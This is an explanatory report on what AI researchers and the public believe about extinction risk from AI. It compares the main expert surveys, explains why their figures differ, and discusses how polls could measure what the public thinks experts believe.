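# What the Public Thinks AI Experts Believe About Extinction Risk

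## The question and its background

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence kills all humans. The idea reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, signed it. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building the technology. Open letters, surveys and resignations have since given the public much the same message, that AI experts are afraid. This raises three separate questions: how far the message is true, whether people have taken it in, and whether it changes what they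 think or want from governments.

The Center said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously, so the list of signatories mattered as much as the statement itself. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that even people working in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

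Roose counted more than 350 names on the first day, and the Center's staff confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The list does not show how many people the Center approached or how many declined, and neither the article nor the press release gives those numbers. The statement went first to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and then passed into several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed it. The 350 signatures would be close to unanimity if 400 people saw the statement, but a small minority if 10,000 did. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, had not signed that day, and neither had Meta's other leaders. Others who did not sign may have disagreed, disliked open letters, or never received the email.

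Both sides claimed the support of researchers who had not spoken publicly, and the list of 350 names was consistent with either claim. Hendrycks said that many researchers voiced concern in private. A week later, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful extinction risk. He cited the computer scientist Chris Manning's view that the field has a "large, quiet majority" who build useful software and do not share the fear.

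Expert agreement took on a more formal role in October 2025 with the publication of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would end only once the public strongly supported such development and there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would keep it safe and under control. It does not specify which scientists count or how many of them would have to agree.

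### Experts' beliefs, public beliefs, and beliefs about experts

Arguments about "what people think of AI risk" often fail to distinguish what experts believe, what the public believes, and what the public believes experts believe. Childhood vaccination is a familiar example. Van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach (2015), in *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, told some participants that 90% of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe, that 90% agree that parents should be required to vaccinate their children, or both. Participants who had not seen the figure guessed, on average, that 84% of medical scientists agreed. That guess is their perceived consensus, the share of experts that a person believes accept a proposition. The perception gap is perceived consensus minus the share measured among experts, so if 90% is right, the gap here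 is about minus six percentage points.

The researchers had to ask about trust in vaccines separately, because participants' guesses about what scientists think don't show whether they trust vaccines themselves. One parent might guess that 84% of scientists favour vaccination and still hesitate to vaccinate. Another might guess 50% and vaccinate on schedule because the family doctor recommends it.

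Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated in June 2023 that 59% of American adults agreed with the Center's sentence. This estimate measured the public's own view. People can agree with the sentence while believing that most AI researchers would reject it, or disagree while believing that the whole field accepts it. To find out whether the public misjudges expert opinion, a pollster has to ask respondents what share of AI researchers they think would agree, and then compare the answers with what researchers say about the same proposition. If the two propositions differed, the wording alone would produce an apparent gap.

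News coverage gives people little basis for judging how many experts hold a view, because headlines tend to read "experts warn" or "scientists say" without giving a number. Haigh, Birch and Pollet (2020), in *Does ‘Scientists believe…’ imply ‘All scientists believe...’?*, showed nine such phrases to 351 people and had them move a slider from "no scientists" to "all scientists". The average answer was 54%, and in a second study it was about 61%. Swapping "experts" for "researchers", or "say" for "believe", made little difference. Answers varied widely between readers, so two people can read the same phrase and come away with quite different ideas of how many experts agree. The researchers removed any topic from the phrases and expected the estimates to change once a headline named one, so the 54% figure does not predict how people would read a headline about AI.

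### What has to be fixed before a percentage means anything

An expert consensus exists when a high share of a defined group of experts accepts one stated proposition. Whether there is a consensus can depend on how high the share must be, which experts are counted, and what the proposition says.

Estimates of expert concern about extinction can be high or low depending on who counts as an expert, and more than one definition is defensible. The Center for AI Safety's website sorts the signatories of its statement on extinction risk into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Dario Amodei of Anthropic appears under the first label and Sam Altman of OpenAI under the second, along with Bill Gates, a congressman and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. A survey of AI researchers would exclude most of the second list. Its designers would also have to decide whether to count engineers at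 AI companies, academics who publish on machine learning but never think about long-term risk, and specialists in AI safety, many of whom chose the field because they were worried about it.

The Center's sentence is about priorities and contains no forecast. A researcher whose p(doom) (the probability that a person gives to AI causing extinction or a comparable disaster) is 2% could sign it in good conscience, because even a 2% chance of such a disaster is reason enough to work on preventing it. A researcher whose p(doom) is 60% could sign it too. Hendrycks told Roose that the sentence was kept short so that people who disagreed about specific risks and remedies could still sign it. This makes it useful for gathering signatures but a poor way to learn what the signatories expect to happen.

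Two kinds of percentage are also easy to confuse in this debate. "10% of researchers expect extinction" is a share of people, while "Researchers put the chance of extinction at 10%" is an average or other summary of their forecasts. The second could be true even if no researcher thought extinction likely. Turning forecasts into a consensus figure requires choosing a cut-off, such as 5%, and counting the researchers who put the chance at or above it. The resulting share depends on the cut-off.

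People also differ on how many scientists must agree before there is a consensus. When a team led by the communication researcher Asheley Landrum asked people what percentage was needed, the average answer was 62%, with a standard deviation of 21 points, as Landrum and Slater report in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research*. Some people would therefore accept about half, while others would require more than 80%. Climate communicators usually have something like 97% in mind. If someone reads that "there is a scientific consensus", believes it, and then estimates that 60% of scientists agree, a researcher expecting a number in the nineties would conclude that the message had failed, even though the reader may have accepted it completely.

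Landrum and Slater also point out that "scientists agree" can refer to different facts. It might mean that a majority of some voting body backs a claim, or that nearly all of its members do. It might describe what a poll of specialists would find. Or it might mean that the peer-reviewed literature supports the claim or takes it for granted. A field's papers may not address a question on which its members would express strong opinions if asked. Landrum and Slater's deeper concern about percentages is that science does not settle questions by vote. A figure of 97% can also lead people to wonder what the other 3% know and to see them as modern Galileos. Landrum and Slater would rather describe the process. One message they cite explained how a National Academies panel of 20 scientists reviewed hundreds of studies on genetically modified food, and how outside experts then checked the panel's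 report.

That criticism applies differently to AI. A poll of climate scientists summarises a large body of measurements that anyone can inspect. Extinction from AI is a forecast about systems that do not yet exist, so a poll of AI researchers mostly reports their judgement and has much less evidence to summarise. A message about the process would also have less to describe.

### How a survey experiment works

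People who think that experts agree on a danger often worry about it more. The belief about experts may not cause the worry, because people who trust scientists may both assume that scientists agree and share their conclusions. In that case, correcting their estimate of expert agreement would not change how much they worry. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence …*, a study of vaccine attitudes, found that people who perceived more expert consensus worried less about vaccines and supported vaccination policy more, especially if they trusted scientists. It found no evidence that the perception caused these attitudes.

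Researchers usually separate the two with a survey experiment. They might recruit 2,000 people and randomly assign half to read a consensus message (a statement of how many experts agree) and half to read something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment gives the two groups about the same mix of ages, parties and levels of trust in science, with only chance differences between them. It also makes them alike in ways that nobody measured, which statistical adjustment of an ordinary poll cannot guarantee. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the text caused the difference.

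Experiments are artificial even with random assignment. Participants are paid to read the message, nobody contradicts it, and they usually answer minutes later. Landrum and Slater note that most studies of consensus messages compare one group with the other, while some ask each person the same questions before and after the message and compare the changes. The before-and-after design can detect smaller shifts, but it also lets participants see which answer the researchers hope will change.

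Studies often report results as a standardised effect, d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. In the vaccine experiment, the message group put agreement among medical scientists at 89.8% on average and the comparison group at 83.9%. The typical spread was about 10 points, so the 5.9-point difference gives a d of 0.60. The effect was 0.44 for support for vaccination and 0.31 for perceived risk. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the person who read the message scores higher half the time when there is no effect, about 56% of the time when d is 0.2, and about 66% of the time when d is 0.6.

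The 0.60 is hard to interpret, though, because someone who has just read "90%" and then types 90 into a box may have learned something about medical science or may only be repeating the number. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" when a number people have just seen pulls their own answer toward it. The other outcomes are stronger evidence because the message gave no figure for how much to support vaccination that readers could simply copy.

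A confidence interval shows how much chance could have distorted a result. In the vaccine experiment, only 43 people saw no consensus message, against 163 who did. The published standard errors give a 95% interval of roughly half a point to 11 points for the 5.9-point difference between the two groups. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but they don't show that there is none. A wide interval around zero mostly shows that the study had too few participants, while a narrow one is evidence that any effect is small.

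Ordinary polls report the same kind of interval as a "margin of error". Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, gives a margin of 2.2 points. It found that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never developed or developed only once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, so the true share probably lies between about 62% and 66%. The margin accounts for chance in who was sampled but not for the effect of the question's wording, which can easily be larger on an unfamiliar subject.

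### Why people reach for climate

Researchers worked out most of this while studying climate change. Bayes, Bolsen and Druckman, in *A Research Agenda for Climate Change Communication and Public Opinion*, describe a "rare scientific consensus" on the subject that many people, particularly in the United States, still do not accept. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes looked for scientific opposition to human-caused warming and found none. Russill (2018), in *The “Danger” of Consensus Messaging*, describes how that one-page paper, which should have settled the matter, instead started a field with perhaps ten methods of measuring the consensus. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues produced a figure for the consensus that communicators could use in campaigns. Communicators also had a clear explanation for the public's mistake. Interested parties had spent decades promoting the idea that scientists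 were divided, so the obvious remedy was to tell people that scientists agreed. Van der Linden and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, then tested whether correcting that one belief would shift others. Hendrycks's complaint about the "handful of doomers" is similar, in that he thinks the public, and even the profession, underrates how many experts are worried. But climate communicators began with measured agreement close to 100%, whereas nobody has measured anything near that on AI extinction, and in 2023 Hendrycks and Manning gave opposite accounts of what the silent part of the field believed.

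## What surveys of AI researchers show

Most evidence about AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences. The 2023 results are the ones still cited. Late in 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, the lead researcher Katja Grace described the 2024 results as "coming soon". A year later, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the answers of 241 language models with those researchers gave in 2023. The best-known figures therefore show what researchers thought less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

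### How likely researchers think extinction is

In October 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people to take a survey, everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at any of five major AI conferences or in one leading journal. It offered them $50 and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people took part, 15% of those contacted.

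Respondents answered two questions about extinction. For the first, everyone had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second was more direct, and each person got one of three versions at random. The basic version asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another version named human inability to control AI as the cause, and a third added a limit of 100 years.

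| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 37.8% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51.4% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41.2% |

The median answer to the basic question was 5%, so at least half of respondents gave 5% or less. The mean is three times as high because a minority gave very large numbers. Newspapers that reported a "5 percent chance" were quoting the median of widely varying answers, and they usually left out the words about disempowerment. Grace concedes in the FAQ that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. She suspects it may be a small part, since some respondents commented that they had other disasters in mind.

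The second version, which asked only about AI ending or disempowering humanity through a loss of control, got a median answer of 10%, while the broader question got 5%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could end or disempower humanity and so cannot be likelier than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but groups of this size would not differ so much if most researchers had a settled estimate in mind. A gap of a few points between two wordings, or two years, therefore deserves little weight.

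Many respondents were both optimistic and worried. In the first question, 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. The same results could support a headline describing the respondents as hopeful or as frightened.

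Other surveys from those years gave similar or somewhat lower figures. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, collects several. A 2019 survey of machine learning researchers found a median probability of 2% for the "extremely bad" outcome. In 2022, 36% of researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a forecasting study the same year, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%.

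About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, and their views may differ from those of the people who did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined after reading the questions because many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she does most requests from strangers. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard.

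When AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given the social effects of very advanced AI "little" or "very little" thought, the median was still 5%, so committed worriers did not produce that number. The check cannot show how many sceptics chose not to reply, though, and their absence would affect the share of respondents above a given risk threshold more than the median. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, a true share of 31% would have appeared as 47% in the survey. A difference that large seems unlikely because the invitation did not mention risk, but the example shows roughly how far off the published share could be.

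### "Half of AI researchers"

The most famous claim about expert opinion came from the 2022 survey: half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct because they cannot control AI. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, made it the centrepiece of a popular talk, and the physicist Max Tegmark wrote much the same in *Time*. Audiences also heard it compared to boarding an aeroplane that half the engineers who built it gave a 10% chance of crashing.

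Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, traced the number to a survey by AI Impacts. The survey was sent to 4,271 researchers, of whom 738 responded and 162 answered the question about losing control. Half of those, 81 people, gave 10% or more. Sundin called this a response rate of 4% and the claim a "factoid". He added that 149 other people had answered a broader version of the question, where the median was half as high, and that Harris and Tegmark had quoted the more alarming result. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had attributed the answer to more than 700 academics. Melanie Mitchell, another AI researcher, published a fact-check of her own. Sundin also objected to the aeroplane comparison because in 2023 nobody had built the aeroplane or even had a blueprint, so the engineers were guessing about a machine they had never seen.

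The 4% figure is a mistake because it treats people who never saw the question about control as having refused to answer it. AI Impacts explains that it gives most questions to a random fraction of respondents so that it can ask more questions overall, and most of the 738 never saw this one. The relevant response rate is the 17% for the survey as a whole.

The rest of the surveyors' defence applies less well to the 2022 survey. Grace argues that dropouts could hardly have biased the results, because 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. In 2022, only 73% finished, according to Grace and colleagues. If the direct questions about extinction came near the end that year, as they did in 2023, more than a quarter of respondents could have left before reaching them.

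Chance could also have shifted the result, since a share of 50% among 162 answers has a margin of error of nearly eight points either way. But AI Impacts put the same question to 661 people in 2023 and 51.4% gave at least 10%, so the small sample is no longer much of an objection. The result still depends on the wording, since the other two direct questions gave 47% and 41%, and the researchers who answered may not represent researchers in general. A fair version of the claim would be that between 41% and 51% of the researchers who replied in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparably bad.

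Even careful writers still overstate what these figures show. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports its claim of a "broad consensus in the field" about catastrophic risk partly with the 38% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The other 62% gave it a lower chance. Nobody asked them whether the threat is significant and needs attention, though some of them may well agree that it does.

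### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at University College London (UCL), appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", rather than asking for probabilities, and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, defined as catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, which ranked sixteenth. Malicious use ranked first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

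The sample was larger than AI Impacts' and more loosely defined. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020, including social scientists and people who apply AI in other sciences. It offered no payment. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who began the survey. The analysis uses the 4,260 completed responses, or 4.3% of the people invited, and AI Impacts criticises the response rate as low on that basis. Neither sample necessarily represents the whole field.

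The 3% figure for extinction also depends on how the coders drew their categories. They counted "alignment and control", meaning whether AI will act as people intend, separately at 4.0%, and "disempowerment" at 1.0%. One answer could fall into up to three categories, so these two and extinction together cover at most 8.4%. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future systems. Even 8.4% would be a small minority, so it is still safe to conclude that extinction is not what most researchers worry about first.

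The other 97% do not necessarily think the risk is negligible, because the UCL survey asked researchers to name only their greatest worry. Just 7% named jobs, which does not mean that the other 93% are unconcerned about unemployment. Both surveys asked about misinformation. In the UCL survey, 8.8% named it as their greatest worry. When AI Impacts had people rate eleven scenarios separately, 86% said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two samples differ, but hardly by enough to explain a tenfold difference, so most of the gap must come from asking people to pick one thing. Every scenario on AI Impacts' list, including one in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, received one of the top two ratings from more than 30% of respondents.

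### How 3%, 5%, half and 78% can all be true

Another figure in circulation comes from Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which found that 78% of AI experts agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (a table in the same paper gives 77%). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, and 111 answered. They included fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge to which Field belonged. Safety researchers were only about 9% of the sample, however, and even if all of them agreed, leaving them out would lower the figure only to about 75%. The small sample and the 10% response rate are bigger problems.

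Field's statement, like the Center for AI Safety's sentence, contains no forecast. In the same survey, 43% of the experts agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", and 42% agreed that AI that outperforms humans is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77% agreed that their colleagues should be concerned and 43% that the risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Holding both views is sensible, just as an engineer can think the press exaggerates the danger of bridge collapses and still want engineers to think about them.

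A researcher who puts the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10%, but worries most about the fake videos already circulating, would be among the roughly half of respondents at or above 10% in AI Impacts' survey. She would probably agree with Field's statement. She would have answered "misinformation" to the UCL team and been one of the 97%. A colleague who says 5% could give Field and the UCL team the same answers, but would not be in AI Impacts' group at or above 10%. On the basic question in that survey, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, so the median was below 10%, at 5%.

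The four numbers measure a greatest worry, a typical forecast, the share of forecasts above a chosen threshold, and a view about what researchers should do. Each can change while the others stay the same. If fake videos disappeared tomorrow, the 3% might rise even if nobody changed their estimate of how likely extinction is.

### Whether to ask for probabilities at all

The UCL team deliberately avoided probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts, which they describe as an organisation focused on existential risk, treated its respondents as if they had privileged access to the future. In their view, asking for the probability of extinction fixes the subject in advance, leaves no room for other ideas of what counts as a risk, and "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty" among researchers. They draw on studies in the sociology of technology, which have found that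 the people closest to a technology tend to be less sure about it than people one step away, and a single number hides that doubt.

Some people who received the survey have also criticized it. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, told Scientific American that he regretted taking part in 2023 because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully, and noted that nobody asked them to justify their predictions.

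The evidence that casts the most doubt on these estimates comes from a 2023 study of how people answer such questions. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reports that respondents' median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they had to give a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they had to fill in "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. The respondents were college graduates, not AI researchers. Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might happen with their own respondents, though they expect training in mathematics to make the effect smaller. Grace adds in the FAQ that someone who meant 0.0001% would type 0 or 1 into a percentage box, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5. This seems right about rounding, but it is less convincing if many people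 have no number in mind until they see the box. The strange result for the question about control suggests that this is true of some people.

There is still a good case for asking researchers directly about extinction, because commentators had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about it, and only a direct question could show that this was false. AI Impacts also argues that governments act on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is deciding. I don't think asking for probabilities hides the diversity of opinion, since AI Impacts published the full range of answers, from zero to near certainty. The diversity is lost only when someone quotes the median alone. Asking researchers only for their greatest worry would not distinguish one who puts the chance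 of extinction at one in a million from one who puts it at 20% but worries more about war.

The 5% figure is therefore fairly good evidence of what researchers say when asked, which is enough for checking public beliefs about them. It is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

### Newer panels, and comparisons with the public

The most recent expert forecasts come from a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a May and June 2026 survey in which experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within a five-year period. The median forecast was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work by then.

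These figures cannot simply replace the 2023 ones. The outcome includes disasters that most people would survive and excludes a loss of control in which no one dies. The forecasts are also conditional on a scenario, so there is no single overall number. And the panel is not a sample of AI researchers. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), it had 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry. The rest were economists and staff of policy think tanks.

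The panel also asks the public the same questions. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage, compared with 35% among members of the public.

Broader questions usually give the opposite result. In the UCL survey, 54% of researchers said that AI has more benefits than risks, 33% that the two are about equal and 9% that the risks are greater (Tech Brew, 2025). In a British government survey, 28% of the public thought the risks were greater. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared the public with 1,013 AI experts in 2025. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, it found that the experts were more optimistic about the technology, but both groups wanted more regulation. In another survey they describe, 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with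 21% of the public, which helps to explain how experts can be both more hopeful and more alarmed.

### Where researchers agree

Researchers come closest to agreeing on what to do about the risk. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016. Only 17% of the experts Field surveyed thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Two-thirds of the UCL respondents said that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for how those systems affect the world. These majorities are solid but well short of the near-unanimity that climate communicators can cite.

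Researchers have no such majority view on how likely disaster is, and they also disagree about whether the technology that might cause it is coming. In the UCL sample, 51% called artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a person can, inevitable, while 24% disagreed and 25% took neither side. Those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry about five times as often as those who did not (5% against 1%). In 2023, more than half of the researchers asked said that concern about future risks from AI was due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

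Researchers were also divided over the speed of AI progress, and opinion may have shifted. When AI Impacts asked them in 2023 what pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. Feeling optimistic about a slower pace is not the same as favouring a slowdown, so the two results cannot show how many people changed their minds.

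## What people believe AI experts think

Nobody knows whether the public overestimates or underestimates how many AI researchers fear extinction from AI. No pollster appears to have published a question asking people what share of AI researchers expect it or consider it a serious danger. Such a question may have gone unnoticed in the full tables of some survey, particularly in Britain or elsewhere in Europe.

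Pollsters usually ask people for their own opinions. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports an American survey by the British polling firm Public First on topics ranging from job losses to AI girlfriends. In it, 22% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, would wipe out humanity within 100 years. The report doesn't cover what respondents thought researchers expected. Many may have had no idea, since 44% said they had not known that leading AI companies were trying to build a superintelligence.

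That 22% is lower than the 41% of researchers who, in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment within a century. This suggests that the public was less worried than the researchers, although the wordings differ and an answer of exactly 10% would count only on the researchers' side. The comparison doesn't show whether the public knew how worried the researchers were. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. It has the same limit, because it compares the audience's own estimates of the risk with those of AI Impacts' respondents.

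At least one pair of experiments has examined perceived scientific consensus on AI, though the consensus concerned AI that benefits society, not extinction risk. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports that messages about scientific agreement raised perceived consensus, which in turn led to more favourable beliefs, more hope and more support for AI research. Someone who thinks scientists agree about the benefits could still believe that few or many of them fear extinction.

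### One guess, six answers

Suppose a pollster asks a woman what share of AI researchers think AI could wipe out humanity, and she guesses 40%. The perception gap is her guess minus the true share. The figure for the true share could come from any of three sources, each based on a different question. The University College London team asked researchers for their greatest worry, Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities, and Field asked what researchers should care about.

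| What the researchers answered | Share of researchers | Gap for a guess of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk is my greatest worry about AI | 3% | +37 points |
| At least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 37.8% | +2 |
| At least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 41.2% | −1 |
| The same, with no time limit | 47% | −7 |
| The same, through inability to control AI | 51.4% | −11 |
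| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% | −38 |

Neither row is a fair comparison for the respondent's guess, because the pollster did not ask her what researchers worry about most or what they ought to worry about. A journalist could use the same guess to write that the public greatly exaggerates experts' fears, citing the top row, or that the public has no idea how worried experts are, citing the bottom row.

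The rows in between are fairer, but whether her guess is too low or too high depends on what she took "could" to mean. Taken literally, it covers any chance above zero. At least half of the researchers who answered the basic question about extinction or disempowerment gave 5% or more, so even with a cut-off of 5%, her guess is too low by at least ten points. If she took "could" to mean "probably will", her guess should be compared with the share of researchers who gave 50% or more. Grace and colleagues' average of 16.2% means that this share can be at most about 32%, because a larger one would push the average above 16.2% even if everyone else answered zero. Her guess is then too high by at least seven points.

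The remedy is to use the same wording for both groups. A pollster could take AI Impacts' wording, specify a chance of at least 10%, and ask the public how many researchers would give that answer. The researchers' answers would still date from 2023, so if their opinions have changed since then, people who know researchers' current views would appear to be wrong.

### How to ask for a guess

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI research that produced chatbots. In the spring of 2022, the researchers said whether they agreed with about 30 statements and, after each group of statements, guessed what share of their colleagues agreed with each one. The guesses can be compared directly with the measured shares because both concerned the same statements and the same population, people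 who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. The results cover 327 people, about 5% of that population, and 37% of them had heard about the survey on Twitter, so the measured shares may be somewhat off.

Michael and colleagues had people choose a band, such as 20–40% or 40–60%. Bands are quick to answer and avoid false precision, but to calculate an average the researchers had to treat each band as its midpoint. This can create a gap between the average guess and the actual figure even when everyone chooses the right band. For example, 36% agreed with the statement about an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. Everyone who guessed the right band would be counted as guessing 30%, so a perfectly informed field would seem to underestimate its own concern by six points. For a near-unanimous belief like the one about climate change, the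 correct band counts as 90%, and the average guess cannot be higher than that.

A slider from 0 to 100 avoids this problem, but people who have no idea often choose 50, which to them may mean "don't know". When nearly all experts agree, these answers lower the average and make the public appear to underestimate the consensus. On AI extinction, the closest measured shares of experts lie between 41% and 51%, so a public that knew nothing and chose 50 would appear well informed. A "don't know" option would identify some of these people. The pollster should also publish the spread of answers, since an average of 45% could mean that most people answered about 45%, or that half answered 5% and half answered 85%.

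A slider also makes it easy to confuse the chance of extinction with the share of researchers who are worried about it. Someone who has read that researchers put the chance of extinction at 5% might answer 5% when asked what share of researchers are worried. Asking "Out of 100 AI researchers, how many would say…" should make that mistake less common, because a forecast is harder to mistake for a number of people.

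Pollsters can avoid numbers by offering the options "most experts agree", "experts are divided" and "most experts disagree". These are easier for people who do not think in percentages, but they don't show how wrong a respondent is. One respondent may tick "most agree" with 55% in mind and another with 95%. Answers are also hard to compare because, as Landrum and Slater report, people differ widely over how much agreement counts as a consensus. On AI, "divided" is probably the right answer if the cut-off is a 10% chance of disaster, but a person with no information is also likely to choose it. To distinguish an informed answer from a guess, a pollster would have to ask a further question, such as what the respondent thinks experts disagree about.

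Some researchers pay for accuracy, for example with a dollar for any guess within five points. Payment encourages people to report what they believe about experts instead of expressing their own opinion, but it also encourages them to look up the answer. The pollster must also decide in advance which answer is right. For AI, that means choosing a row of the table above and telling respondents which survey will be used to score their guesses. Michael and colleagues gave $10 to charity for each participant, regardless of accuracy.

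The order of questions also affects the answers. If a pollster mentions expert warnings first, some people will infer that experts are worried. If the pollster gives an explicit figure, people may repeat it from memory or give the answer they think the researchers want. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* addresses this concern for climate messages and concludes that the messages do correct misperceptions. But a pollster who wants to know what people already believe should ask before mentioning experts.

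### Researchers guessing about researchers

Even AI researchers, who should know best what their colleagues think, often guessed poorly when surveyed in 2022. Their largest error was expecting 47% of their colleagues to agree that existing techniques, with enough computing power and data, could solve practically any important problem in the field, when only 17% did. They also underestimated how many thought that most research in the field was of dubious scientific value. The actual share was 67%, 19 points higher than they had guessed.

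Michael and colleagues found that people who felt surer of their guesses were not more accurate. Those who called themselves "completely confident" missed by 20.9 points on average, while the "slightly confident", who did best, missed by 18.5. The difference is small, but a pollster could not expect more accurate answers by keeping only the respondents who felt sure.

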